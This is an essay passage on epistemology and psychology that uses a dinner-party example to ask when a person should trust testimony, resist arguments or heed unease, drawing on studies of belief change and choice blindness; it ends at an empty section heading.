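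Suppose Ruth knows that her car is in the car park. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't is misleading, because it supports something false. Ruth can work this out, so she knows that all such evidence is misleading. People should disregard evidence they know to be misleading, so it seems to follow that Ruth may disregard anything anyone ever tells her about the car being somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a car owner who reasons this way. He dismisses a reliable colleague who saw a car just like his towed away, then a phone call from the towing service, and finally his own failure to find the car.

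Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Ruth knows where her car is until her colleague says it was towed. She may then no longer know where it is, and if so, she no longer knows that his report is misleading and has no right to disregard it. Suppose she was 95% sure that the car was there, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that her colleague was ten times as likely to report a towing if the car was gone as if it was still there. His report lowers her odds to 1.9 to 1, or about 66%, which is too low for knowledge.

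This answer does not cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose a stranger mentions that he saw a car of the same colour being towed. Ruth should be very slightly less sure, but presumably she still knows where her car is. If so, she still knows that the stranger's remark is misleading, and apparently she is allowed to ignore it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who raised this problem, thinks Harman's supporters can escape it only by giving up the principle that one may disregard evidence one knows to be misleading, and giving that up sounds bizarre.

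Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects an earlier step, the claim that someone who knows a thing is thereby in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. In his example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher told her, but she also realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie said the school had cancelled it, she couldn't reasonably dismiss this. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, similarly object that Harman lets people know in advance that all contrary evidence is misleading, which amounts to saying that "knowledge isn't vulnerable until it is". They think the paradox casts doubt on the widely held principle that a person knows whatever she properly deduces from what she knows. Elena's case also challenges this principle, since she could easily deduce that if there is an exam, anyone who denies it is wrong.

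Kripke noticed a further gap in Harman's answer, which matters most for conversation. A quick-thinking dogmatist can act before the evidence arrives. While Ruth still knows where her car is, she could reason that her colleague might talk her out of something true, and so avoid him. Harman's answer doesn't apply to her, because she never hears the report that would have destroyed her knowledge.

### When free evidence does harm

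The usual objection to avoiding evidence comes from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds similar earlier results in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem concerns someone who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks they are. She updates by Bayes' rule, and the evidence costs her nothing. Good proved that her expected utility is never lower if she looks at the evidence before deciding than if she decides at once. If U(a) is the value of doing *a*, and E is the expected value, then

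max E[U(a)] ≤ E[max E[U(a) | evidence]]

where "max" means that she picks the best available act. On the left she picks it now, and on the right she picks it after seeing the evidence. Looking can't make her worse off on average, because she can always do what she would have done anyway, and she does something else only when the evidence makes it the better choice. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that is itself uncertain, which describes most of what people hear at dinner.

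Suppose that, before the dinner, Ruth has to decide whether Colin should run the office holiday fund. Appointing him is worth 10 if he is honest and −30 if he is dishonest, while keeping the present treasurer is worth 0. Her credence that Colin is dishonest is 20%, so appointing him has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and she should appoint him.

Now a colleague offers his opinion for free. He is right about four people in five, whether they are honest or not. He has a 32% chance of calling Colin dishonest, which would raise Ruth's credence that Colin is dishonest to 50%. Appointing Colin would then be worth −10, so she would leave the fund where it is. He has a 68% chance of calling Colin honest, which would lower her credence to about 6% and make appointing Colin worth about 7.6. Her expected utility is about 0.68 × 7.6, or 5.2, if she listens, compared with 2 if she doesn't.

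The barrister's opinion is also free. Suppose again that he would always convince Ruth if Colin were dishonest, and would convince her nine times in ten if Colin were honest. Suppose she also knows that she will refuse to appoint Colin once she is convinced. If she listens, she will appoint him only if he is honest and the barrister fails to convince her, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Her expected utility is then 0.8, compared with 2 if she doesn't listen, so she would do better to leave before the barrister gives his opinion.

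Ruth's case is consistent with Good's theorem, because she doesn't update as it requires. Someone who did would notice that the barrister nearly always convinces people, raise her credence only from 20% to about 22%, and appoint Colin anyway, so she would lose nothing by staying. Ruth loses because she will treat a nearly worthless argument as a strong one. As Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*, Good assumed that the agent is certain she will update correctly, and if she isn't certain, rationality can require her to turn down free and relevant information.

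With these numbers, Ruth is better off leaving only if the barrister would convince her more than three times in four when Colin is honest. If he would convince her half the time, listening is worth 4, so she should stay even though she may come away too sure of his case.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow doubt the theorem on other grounds. They advise instead making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and they think gathering information is rational only when it is a way of doing that. This fits Ruth's case well, because she wants her decision to depend on whether Colin is honest, and after an evening with the barrister it would depend mainly on whether the barrister had argued well that night.

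The philosopher Bob Beddor has used Good's result against Kripke's quick-thinking dogmatist. According to the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic paradoxes, he argues that it is irrational to intend to avoid counterevidence, because it is irrational to intend to do something one can foresee will be irrational. That seems right if the dogmatist would judge the evidence properly once she heard it. The argument doesn't apply to someone who has good grounds to expect that she would misjudge it, such as a record of how earlier evenings with the same host turned out.

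This is the best case for leaving a conversation. Unlike the dogmatist, who leaves because she is sure she is right, Ruth can leave while quite unsure about Colin, because her reason is the host's skill and her own weakness for it. She can also ask someone else about Colin the next day, which a dogmatist would see no point in doing.

Leaving has drawbacks that the example omits. Had Ruth stayed away from the dinner, she would never have heard about the hotel bill. She may also care about the person she is leaving. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, imagines a good friend who lost his job, spent months at home on social media and began to repeat parts of the QAnon conspiracy theory. McCormick would stay and listen, unwilling to adopt his beliefs but trying to understand what drew him to them. She thinks this carries less risk of losing knowledge,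 because the listener never treats the belief as one that might be true. Fantl doubts that many people can do it well. A listener deceives her friend if she hides her closed mind, and will probably put him off if she announces it.

McCormick's approach is sensible for people who can keep to it. But the listener must be able to decide in advance that nothing she hears will move her, and Ruth has trouble with the barrister because she can't.

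### False beliefs are just as safe

Holding firm protects a belief whether or not it is true. If Ruth had started out wrongly convinced that Colin was a thief, she could have dismissed the accounts department's explanation of the hotel bill as one more clever argument. Alexander thinks most people should refuse to let anyone argue them into a belief that sounds weird, but he acknowledges that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He also thinks that people who never acquired his helplessness are more likely to fall for cranks, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

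The encyclopedia entry describes how Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher, when measuring the elementary electric charge with tiny charged droplets, discounted some droplets because the results lay too far from the plausible range. This made the measurement more precise, and Millikan received the Nobel Prize in 1923. More than fifty years later, the physicist Gerald Holton read the original notebooks and was dismayed to find how many contrary results Millikan had left out. Discarding the outliers helped because the range was already about right. If it had been wrong, the same practice would have made Millikan more confident of a wrong figure.

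A law student commenting on Alexander's essay offered *Buck v. Bell* (1927) as a case on the other side. The United States Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilization, and the student, who had been researching the period, found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. The only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, who gave no reasons. The student thought Butler was wrong about everything else and conceded that he might just have been lucky. The case shows what a society might lose if everyone gave in to arguments they couldn't answer, though one case picked for its outcome can't show that people who hold firm are right more often than others.

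So the policy needs limits. Alexander trusts his own reasoning about most things, and suspends it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks doctors are right to ignore exciting new studies, given an estimate he had heard that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. But doctors can wait because institutions sift the studies and tell them what to conclude. Ruth has no such institution to tell her about Colin, so if she ignores every argument about him, she has to look for the facts herself.

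A person can also base the limit on her own track record. One LessWrong reader suggested that people test their judgement by predicting something hidden and then checking. Ruth could do this with expense claims, but it wouldn't work for Noah's Flood, because nobody can check the answer. Alexander could tell without checking that he had been wrong at least three times, though not which three, because the theories that had convinced him contradicted one another.

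An argument also deserves less weight in a hostile setting, where the speaker would gain from its success and would have kept quiet about anything that counted against it. Another LessWrong reader added that a person with a reputation for being persuadable attracts unsavoury characters. If so, the arguments she hears will get worse the more readily she gives in, and she will overestimate their quality if she judges by the arguments she heard before.

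This last limit is easy to abuse, since anyone losing an argument can decide that the other person is hostile. Ruth can guard against that by relying only on what she knew before the argument began. If she knew when she accepted the invitation that her host was a barrister with a grudge against Colin, she has a reason to discount what the host says. She should give that suspicion much less weight if it first occurs to her after she has run out of replies.

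## The case for trusting by default and relying on unspoken judgement

Ruth has never seen the hotel bill. She believed the host when he told her that Colin had claimed it twice, and she has based all her calculations since then on that. If someone asked why she believes it, she could only say that the host told her, which is a good reason only if he is usually right about such things.

How much this matters depends on how often the host would tell such a story when it was false. Suppose that one in five dishonest colleagues and one in ten honest ones would claim a bill twice, and that the host would certainly mention a real double claim. If he had a one in a hundred chance of telling the story when it was false, Ruth should put the chance that Colin is dishonest at 32%, barely below the 33% she reached by taking the host at his word. If he had a one in ten chance, her estimate should be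 27%.

She doesn't know which figure is right, and few people know the right figure for anyone they have dinner with. If she trusts by default, she doesn't need to know it as long as nothing seems wrong.

### Believing what people say

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and another to believe what others tell them. David Hume had argued that people trust testimony because they find that reports usually match the facts. Reid replied that if this were so, small children would be the least trusting and would grow more trusting as they learned, but they believe almost anything and experience makes them warier. He also thought that most people would have to give up nearly everything they had ever heard if they needed to find a reason before believing it.

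The argument from children explains where trust comes from but doesn't justify it, since the same trust leads children to believe in the tooth fairy. The other argument is harder for defenders of the explicit-reasons rule to answer. Ruth knows her date of birth only because people told her. A defender can say that she has a good reason to believe them, because parents and registrars seldom get birthdays wrong. But C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), asks how anyone could have established that sort of thing for herself. Nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of what people say against the facts, and most of what a person knows about other people's reliability also came from other people.

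Tyler Burge tries to show that default trust is justified as well as natural. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he defends the principle that a person is entitled to accept something she understands, and that someone presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, in his sense, is a right to a belief that the believer need not be able to explain or even understand. (Neil Levy makes a related claim about nudges, some of which he thinks give people reasons.)

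Burge argues that if Ruth can understand a message, it probably comes from a rational being. One function of reason is to arrive at truths, whatever the reasoner wants. So a message she understands is likely to be true, other things being equal. He compares relying on someone's word with relying on memory in a long proof. A mathematician on the thirtieth line doesn't add a premise that she remembers the fifth correctly. Her memory just keeps the fifth line available, and Burge thinks another person's word can pass on a claim in much the same way.

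The obvious problem for Burge is that liars are rational too. He can reply that lying departs from the purpose of reason, and that a listener may ignore the possibility until she sees some sign of it. That seems fair when Ruth asks a stranger the way to the station. It is less reassuring when a man is talking about someone he may resent, and Ruth may not know about the grudge.

Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that we have no right to believe a speaker without assessing him. She thinks a listener should always consider whether the speaker is sincere and knows about the subject, and that a listener who doesn't is gullible even if what she hears happens to be true. Ruth only has to judge one man on one matter, without proving that people in general are reliable, which may well be impossible.

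Fricker does not require Ruth to say how she judges the host. Listeners take in many of the relevant signs, such as a change of tone, without being aware of them. If someone asked Ruth afterwards why she believed him, she might be able to say only that he seemed normal. So a leading critic of default trust also relies on unspoken judgement, and in most conversations her view and Burge's lead to the same advice. They differ over a listener who has stopped paying attention, perhaps because the wine is good and the host is funny. Burge's principle allows her to go on believing him as long as she has no reason for doubt. Fricker would say that she has given up the checking that made it reasonable to believe him. Ruth is safer with Fricker's version, because a skilful host can make people stop paying attention.

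In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski bases trust in others on trust in oneself. We can't show that our own eyes, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so anyone who thinks at all trusts these faculties without proof. On reflection, we find that other people have the same faculties and the same natural desire for truth, so consistency requires us to give them some trust too.

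This gives Ruth reason to think that the host forms his beliefs about as well as she forms hers. It doesn't show that he tells her what he believes, or all of it. Ruth can be mistaken about what she sees, but the host could also mislead her deliberately, for example because he has a grudge against Colin.

Zagzebski also thinks that a person should sometimes let someone else's belief replace her own reasons instead of adding it to them. The person should do this when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the other believes than by working it out herself. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice when the authority is wrong. A devoted cult member might sincerely make the judgement Zagzebski describes, and would then have lost her best chance of discovering that it was mistaken.

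### What listeners check

Ruth can rely on unspoken checking only if people are good at it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that they must be fairly good. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them so often that listening would no longer benefit them, and people would have stopped talking to one another. The paper compares a listener to a pedestrian in a busy street, who trusts strangers not to walk into her but still watches them a little. Listeners watch the speaker for signs of competence and goodwill, and check whether what he says fits what they already believe. Even preschool children prefer to learn a new word from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

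Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks people are much harder to fool than most writers suppose, and that they more often go wrong by rejecting truths than by accepting falsehoods. He thinks they consider how plausible a claim is, how good the arguments for it are, and how many others agree, as well as the speaker's access to the facts, track record, and interests.

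Mercier's evidence includes the poor record of mass persuasion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Mercier also points out that many people who accept a wild rumour do very little about it. In 2016 a story spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to investigate, but hardly any of the others who said they believed it did more than leave the restaurant a bad review.

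The elections are a poor guide to Ruth's dinner, however, because most voters already have a party and each campaign has an opponent who answers back. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Ruth had only a mild opinion of Colin, and nobody at the table spoke up for him.

Mercier's cues would still help her somewhat. She might wonder how the host, who doesn't work at the firm, found out about a hotel bill. She could put that question into words, so the explicit-reasons rule allows a good deal of ordinary vigilance. The policies differ on cues she can't describe, such as a feeling that the host is lying.

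The evidence on those cues is discouraging. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of about two hundred studies in which people judged whether someone was lying, mostly without special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies but mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. They were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to suspect someone who was lying as someone who was telling the truth. If Ruth starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the host is lying, feeling suspicious should raise her estimate to about 12%.

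Kourken Michaelian concludes from such findings, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), that testimony is reliable because speakers are usually honest, not because listeners are vigilant. Sperber replied in the same year that speakers are honest because listeners are vigilant. A liar has to worry about being found out later, even if nobody can read his face at the time. This seems right, and most of the experiments leave it out, since the judges were watching strangers they would never deal with again.

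But fear of discovery deters only false statements. Everything the host said about the treasurer and the builder could be true, in which case checking it would not expose him. The same goes for leaving out that Colin repaid the money. Listeners also overlook some things they could check. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people were about as convinced by several news articles that relied on one source as by several with separate sources. If three guests told Ruth they had doubts about Colin, she might count three independent opinions when all three had got their doubts from the host.

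### Jams, courses and teachers

Another argument for relying on unspoken judgement is that having to state reasons can make judgement worse. The best-known evidence is *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th in a larger set. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained in writing why they had chosen their university subject.

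In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching demonstration of the experiment, the experimenter then throws the forms away. A second experimenter, who doesn't know which group a student belongs to, asks for anonymous ratings from 1 to 9.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports how closely students' ratings of jams matched the experts' ranking. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had. The usual explanation is that a jam's taste depends on many things, only some of which are easy to put into words. A student who has to give reasons mentions that a jam is chunky or tart, and then rates it by those qualities.

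In their second study, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about psychology courses and compared their choices with expert opinion. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a volunteer's summary of the paper, the experts were students who had already taken the courses. One group only read about nine courses. A second wrote down reasons for and against taking each, and a third rated every piece of information by whether it made them more or less likely to enrol.

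Giving reasons and rating every piece of information both led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion. But AcaWiki reports that the students who gave reasons differed significantly from the first group only in which courses they signed up for, not in how they rated them. Rating every piece of information did more harm, apparently because it made all the courses seem similar. The larger study is therefore weaker evidence against giving reasons than the jam study is.

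The jam result also has problems. The students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the earlier ones. In a first version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though the sample was too small to show much. Students may also have changed their ratings to match their reasons in order to look consistent, but discarding their written reasons should have reduced that. And a student who disagrees with the experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Newell and Shanks point out in The MIT Press Reader that very few studies show that giving reasons makes people's choices worse, rather than just less like someone else's.

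No large direct replication of the jam study seems to have been published. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report averages close to the original ones, but their demonstration is meant to teach the effect and shouldn't count as a test of it.

Research by Nalini Ambady is closer to Ruth's situation, because it concerns judging people. In her early work, people watched 10-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated them on traits such as confidence. Those ratings correlated at more than 0.7 with how the teachers' own students judged them after a whole term. Years later, as The MIT Press Reader describes, she compared four groups of raters. One rated the teachers at once, another counted backwards in nines while watching, a third spent a minute after each clip listing reasons, and a fourth waited a minute without listing any. The raters who listed reasons did much worse than the other three groups,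 which were about equally accurate, so delay alone doesn't explain the harm, though it might with the jams. Here too, however, accuracy was measured against other people's impressions. Students may give good marks to a teacher who is warm and confident, and a short clip shows warmth far better than it shows whether somebody cheats on his expenses.

Whether giving reasons helps or harms judgement probably depends heavily on the kind of question. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. According to AcaWiki, analysing reasons did not change the decisions of people who knew more about their own attitudes, and it might help people whose first preferences were poor. Wilson, Lisle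 and colleagues (1993) also grant that the attitudes people form after analysing their reasons could be better informed and less impulsive in some respects. They still expect harm in many cases, because they assume that people left to themselves often choose well enough.

Ruth can reason about whether Colin padded his expenses because there are receipts. That makes the question more like the length of the Amazon than the taste of jam. Whether the host is up to something may be more like the taste of jam, where reasoning helps less.

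Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a stronger claim than these experiments support, that judgement improves when a person stops thinking altogether. In one of their studies, 60% of people who solved anagrams before choosing among four imaginary cars picked the best one, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. But in a later experiment by another team, with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether they had thought about it or not. Newell and Shanks prefer Herbert Simon's account, that intuition is simply recognition. If they are right, Ruth's sense of people is only as good as what she has learned from earlier cases. She has sat through hundreds of dinners but has seldom found out afterwards which hosts were misleading her.

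### Unease as an alarm

The blogger Aella argues in her essay *Frame Control* (2021) that the most harmful influence consists of implications too small to name. She uses "frame" to mean all the assumptions a person brings to the world, including their values and their view of themselves, most of which they could not state. People who argue, recommend things or even bully are trying to change someone's frame openly, so the target can at least see that they want something. In frame control, the target ends up with the other person's assumptions without knowing how it happened.

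In one of the essay's examples, a man declines to come to the shop, saying he went last time. In most households the remark implies nothing more, but in some it also implies that going was a sacrifice and that his partner now owes him something. Anyone who objected to the remark would sound mad, as they would if they objected to any of the next hundred. The explicit-reasons rule would block very little here, because it applies to one claim at a time, and it is true that he went last time.

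Aella's remedy is to pay careful attention to one's own sensations. A person who feels unsettled by someone may take the feeling seriously even if she can't explain it and everyone else finds him delightful. She should also ignore his intentions, since many people who control others in this way sincerely believe they mean well.

Relying on unspoken judgement has some merit, because a feeling might register the combined weight of many small signs that nobody could list. Asking someone to explain a feeling too early can also mislead them. If Ruth has to say at once why the host makes her uneasy, she may pick something that is easy to say, such as his loud voice. Her sister will reply that plenty of honest people are loud. Ruth may then decide that she had no reason to be uneasy, although her sister has only rebutted a poor description of her unease.

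But one of the essay's own examples raises a serious difficulty for its remedy. When Aella's father ordered her to end all contact with her best friend, she was angry, and then felt guilty about it because he had taught her that her anger was a sign of corruption. The anger and the guilt were both sensations that careful attention would have found. She can now say that the anger was the one to trust, but she had to see her father differently before she could tell.

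Anna Salamon, who co-wrote *Cached Selves*, objected in a comment that she couldn't tell what the essay's main claims were. She wanted separate claims, each with its own evidence, so that readers could ask how the world would look different if a given claim were true rather than false. She thought this especially important because the essay urged readers to shut certain people out of their lives. Her deliberately uncharitable paraphrase was roughly that something terrible exists but looks normal, and that readers should trust the writer to recognise it even though she can't describe it well enough for others to check. Salamon didn't object to a reader simply leaving someone who made her feel crazy, but she worried about a whole community using the idea to decide whom to exclude. She later commented that the concept might mix something harmful with mere disagreeableness or ordinary leadership.

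Aella answered that she would prefer to make checkable claims, but that the subject seemed elusive by nature and she could only write about it vaguely or not at all. She shared some of the worry, and said that the defences it called for might be "very close to poison".

Another reader, TekhneMakre, defended Aella, arguing that someone in this situation has lost confidence in her own point of view, partly because she has no coherent account to set against the other person's. If she has to produce one before acting, she will stay where she is. She may have to say no and get away with only a rough idea that something is badly wrong, and work out later what it was.

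Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate leaving from accusing. Suppose one host in twenty manipulates his guests, and Ruth feels uneasy with 80% of those hosts and with 20% of the others, perhaps because she is shy. When she feels uneasy, the chance that the host is manipulating her is about 17%. If staying with a manipulator would be ten times as bad as missing the rest of a pleasant evening, she should still go home, because staying is on average about 1.7 times as bad as leaving. But if she told her friends that the host was a manipulator every time she felt uneasy, she would be wrong about five times in six. So TekhneMakre is right about leaving, and Salamon about what one may ask others to believe.

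That is little help to people who can't easily leave. A child can't walk out on her father, and an adult may depend on the person who unsettles her for her job or all her friendships. The more she would lose by leaving, the more she needs to know whether the feeling is right, and a friend who listens patiently while she tries to put it into words could help her more than any general policy.

### Alarms that someone else sets off

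Other people can also produce the feeling of being manipulated. As Ruth leaves, the host might tell her that Colin is very good at getting people on his side, and that nobody notices until it is too late. On Monday Colin brings her a coffee, as he often does, and for the first time it makes her uneasy. If she treats this unease as new evidence that Colin is manipulating her, she is counting the host's remark twice.

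Aella's essay acknowledges that people who control others may accuse someone else of frame control to make him doubt himself. In the discussion with Aella, a commenter pointed out that explaining frame control is itself an attempt to give people a frame, although readers of an essay are free to reject it.

The idea that manipulators often seem kind needs particular care. Kindness doesn't prove good character, but by Bayes' rule, if Colin's kindness made it more likely that he was manipulating Ruth, unkindness would have to make it less likely. If she would have been suspicious whatever he did on Monday, his behaviour gives her no evidence either way, and her suspicion still rests entirely on what the host said in the hall. She could instead think back to how Colin treated her before anyone warned her about him.

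People can also change their minds without noticing, and so never sense that something is wrong. Ruth liked the host, and nothing about the treasurer or the builder troubled her while she was laughing at the stories. If she had trusted by default and waited for a sense that something was wrong, she would probably have gone home at 50% and not worried about it.

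## Do people notice when a conversation has changed their beliefs?

Each of the three policies depends on Ruth noticing something, whether a pull towards a new view, an argument that is moving her, or a sense that something is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people notice changes in their own opinions. They often record someone's opinion, change it, and then ask her what she used to think.

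### Remembering the old opinion

In the classic 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students about several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students came back a couple of weeks later to discuss bussing, with supporters and opponents in separate groups. In each group, someone secretly working for the experimenters argued strongly for the other side. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports that the students tended to move towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to what they now thought than to what they had actually said.

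These students could hear that somebody was arguing against them. So a person can know that someone is trying to persuade her and still not notice how much he has changed her mind. Ruth may be on her guard against the barrister all evening and still go home misremembering what she thought when she arrived.

Wolfe and Williams ran two similar experiments with texts instead of conversation. At the start of a semester, they asked undergraduates how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). They invited back only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first experiment, 128 of these students returned 7 to 11 weeks later, read roughly 1,900 words of scientific evidence and argument for one side, and rated their belief again. The experimenter then took that sheet away and asked them to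 circle, on a new one, the number they had chosen at the start of the semester.

Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings so that they could analyse both camps together. Lower numbers in the table therefore mean more extreme views on either side.

| | Belief at the start | Belief after reading | Recalled starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text against their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
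| Experiment 1, text supporting their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, text against their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text supporting their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first row, the students' belief moved by 1.79 points and their memory of the old belief moved by 1.35, about three quarters as far. On average, they noticed only about a quarter of the change.

In the second experiment, 117 students read the text on paper as if studying for an exam, and they could underline it or take notes. Afterwards they listed all the evidence they could remember for each side. The result was almost the same as in the first experiment. Students who remembered the text better did not report their old belief noticeably more accurately in either experiment, so Ruth shouldn't assume that paying attention would make her notice a change.

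The three-quarters figure probably overstates the effect a little. Students whose text supported their view also remembered their original view as more moderate than it had been, by 0.42 points in each experiment. This may be because Wolfe and Williams picked people with extreme answers, some of whom would have answered more moderately on another day. If we subtract this group's shifts from the other group's, the shift in memory was a bit less than two thirds of the shift in belief in the second experiment and slightly more than that in the first.

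Suppose that Ruth's memory also follows her belief two thirds of the way. She moves from 20% to 50% over dinner and comes home thinking that she had started at about 40%. If she now applies the explicit-reasons rule, she looks for a reason to have moved 10 points instead of 30. The hotel bill is reason enough, since evidence that doubles the odds would take someone from 40% to about 57%. She might conclude that she had been rather cautious about Colin, when 17 of her 30 points have nothing to support them.

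We don't know how well these numbers apply to a dinner. The students had weeks to forget their first answer, while Ruth has one evening. Few of them had children, and Wolfe and Williams suggest some may have had no real opinion until they were asked. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, thinks the results would probably be different for deeply held beliefs. But Ruth's opinion of Colin isn't deeply held either, and she may have even less to remember than the students did, because she never put a number on it before the dinner.

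### Why memory follows the present opinion

The psychologist Michael Ross (not the Ross who ran the suicide-note experiments) proposed in 1989 that people infer their past attitudes instead of recalling them. A person starts from what she thinks now, then asks herself whether she is likely to have changed. If she assumes that her opinions on such things are stable, she concludes that she has always thought roughly the same. On Ross's account, the students who discussed bussing made that assumption, and it misled them because the confederate had just changed their minds.

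The same account implies that people could also overestimate how much a conversation changed their beliefs. If Ruth believes that nobody can sit next to the barrister without coming to agree with him, she may remember her earlier view of Colin as kinder than it was.

Wolfe and Williams offer another explanation, which is compatible with Ross's. They propose that people judge their old belief from whatever comes to mind most easily, which, after reading 1,900 words on spanking, is the text. The students' earlier answer may have rested on a vague feeling or a childhood memory. Wolfe and Williams report that when they varied which question came first in later research, the order made no difference, which suggests that the students were not simply copying the new rating they had just written down.

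Knowing which explanation matters more would help in choosing a remedy. If people go wrong mainly because they assume their beliefs haven't changed, reminding them that opinions change might help. If the old belief left hardly any trace in memory, a reminder would only make them guess differently, and they would need a written record of what they used to believe.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds doesn't solve the problem, because they have to remember their old opinion to answer. Wolfe and Williams point to experiments in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy. Participants often say that reading made their views more extreme, but their ratings before and after tend not to show it. So if Ruth asks herself on the way home whether the dinner changed her mind, she could miss a real change or believe in one that didn't happen.

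### Defending an opinion one never gave

Other people can also tell Ruth what she used to think. At dinner she politely agreed that Colin was a bit slippery. Suppose the host says at the door that she has obviously never trusted Colin. She might correct the host, or she might start to explain why she never trusted Colin.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University studied a similar situation in a 2005 experiment. They showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they then used a conjuring trick to present the rejected face as the one the person had chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. People often failed to notice the switch and readily explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness" and the invented explanations "confabulation".

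In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse two of each participant's answers about moral issues. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

The best-known version took place during the Swedish election campaign of 2010. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people in Malmö and Lund how they meant to vote and how far they agreed with twelve statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While each of 113 people filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers favouring the other side. He hid this sheet, which had glue on its back, under his notebook. When he laid the notebook on the finished form, the sheet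 stuck over the real answers. He then asked for the reasons behind the answers, so someone who wanted a higher petrol tax might be asked to explain why she wanted a lower one.

On average, Hall and colleagues altered about seven of each person's answers and asked them to explain four of those. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of people corrected none. Those who corrected an answer said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. Many others gave knowledgeable arguments for the altered position. People who called themselves politically engaged missed as many alterations as everyone else.

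The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers together. For 92% of the participants the total favoured the side they had not been supporting, and all of them accepted the total as their own. Their voting intentions moved towards that side by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points among 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not changed. One in ten switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

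The effect on votes did not reappear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same method before the 2015 presidential election, with trained magicians as interviewers. The 56 people they interviewed noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, and none of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. In an online version, the 2,472 people whose answers were altered noticed 45% of the alterations and changed their voting intentions about as rarely as people whose answers stayed the same. Some of those interviewed face to face said the questions didn't cover what they really believed about politics, while others felt too strongly to vote for the other side. People can evidently overlook a change to one of their answers and still keep the larger opinion it belongs to.

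Rieznik and colleagues also found weak evidence that people register more than they report. Online participants rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 74 out of 100 for altered answers they hadn't tried to change and 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. This gives some support to the idea that unease can act as an alarm. But the six-point difference is an average over hundreds of people, and one person would struggle to feel a difference that small, let alone know its cause.

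### How long the false opinion lasts

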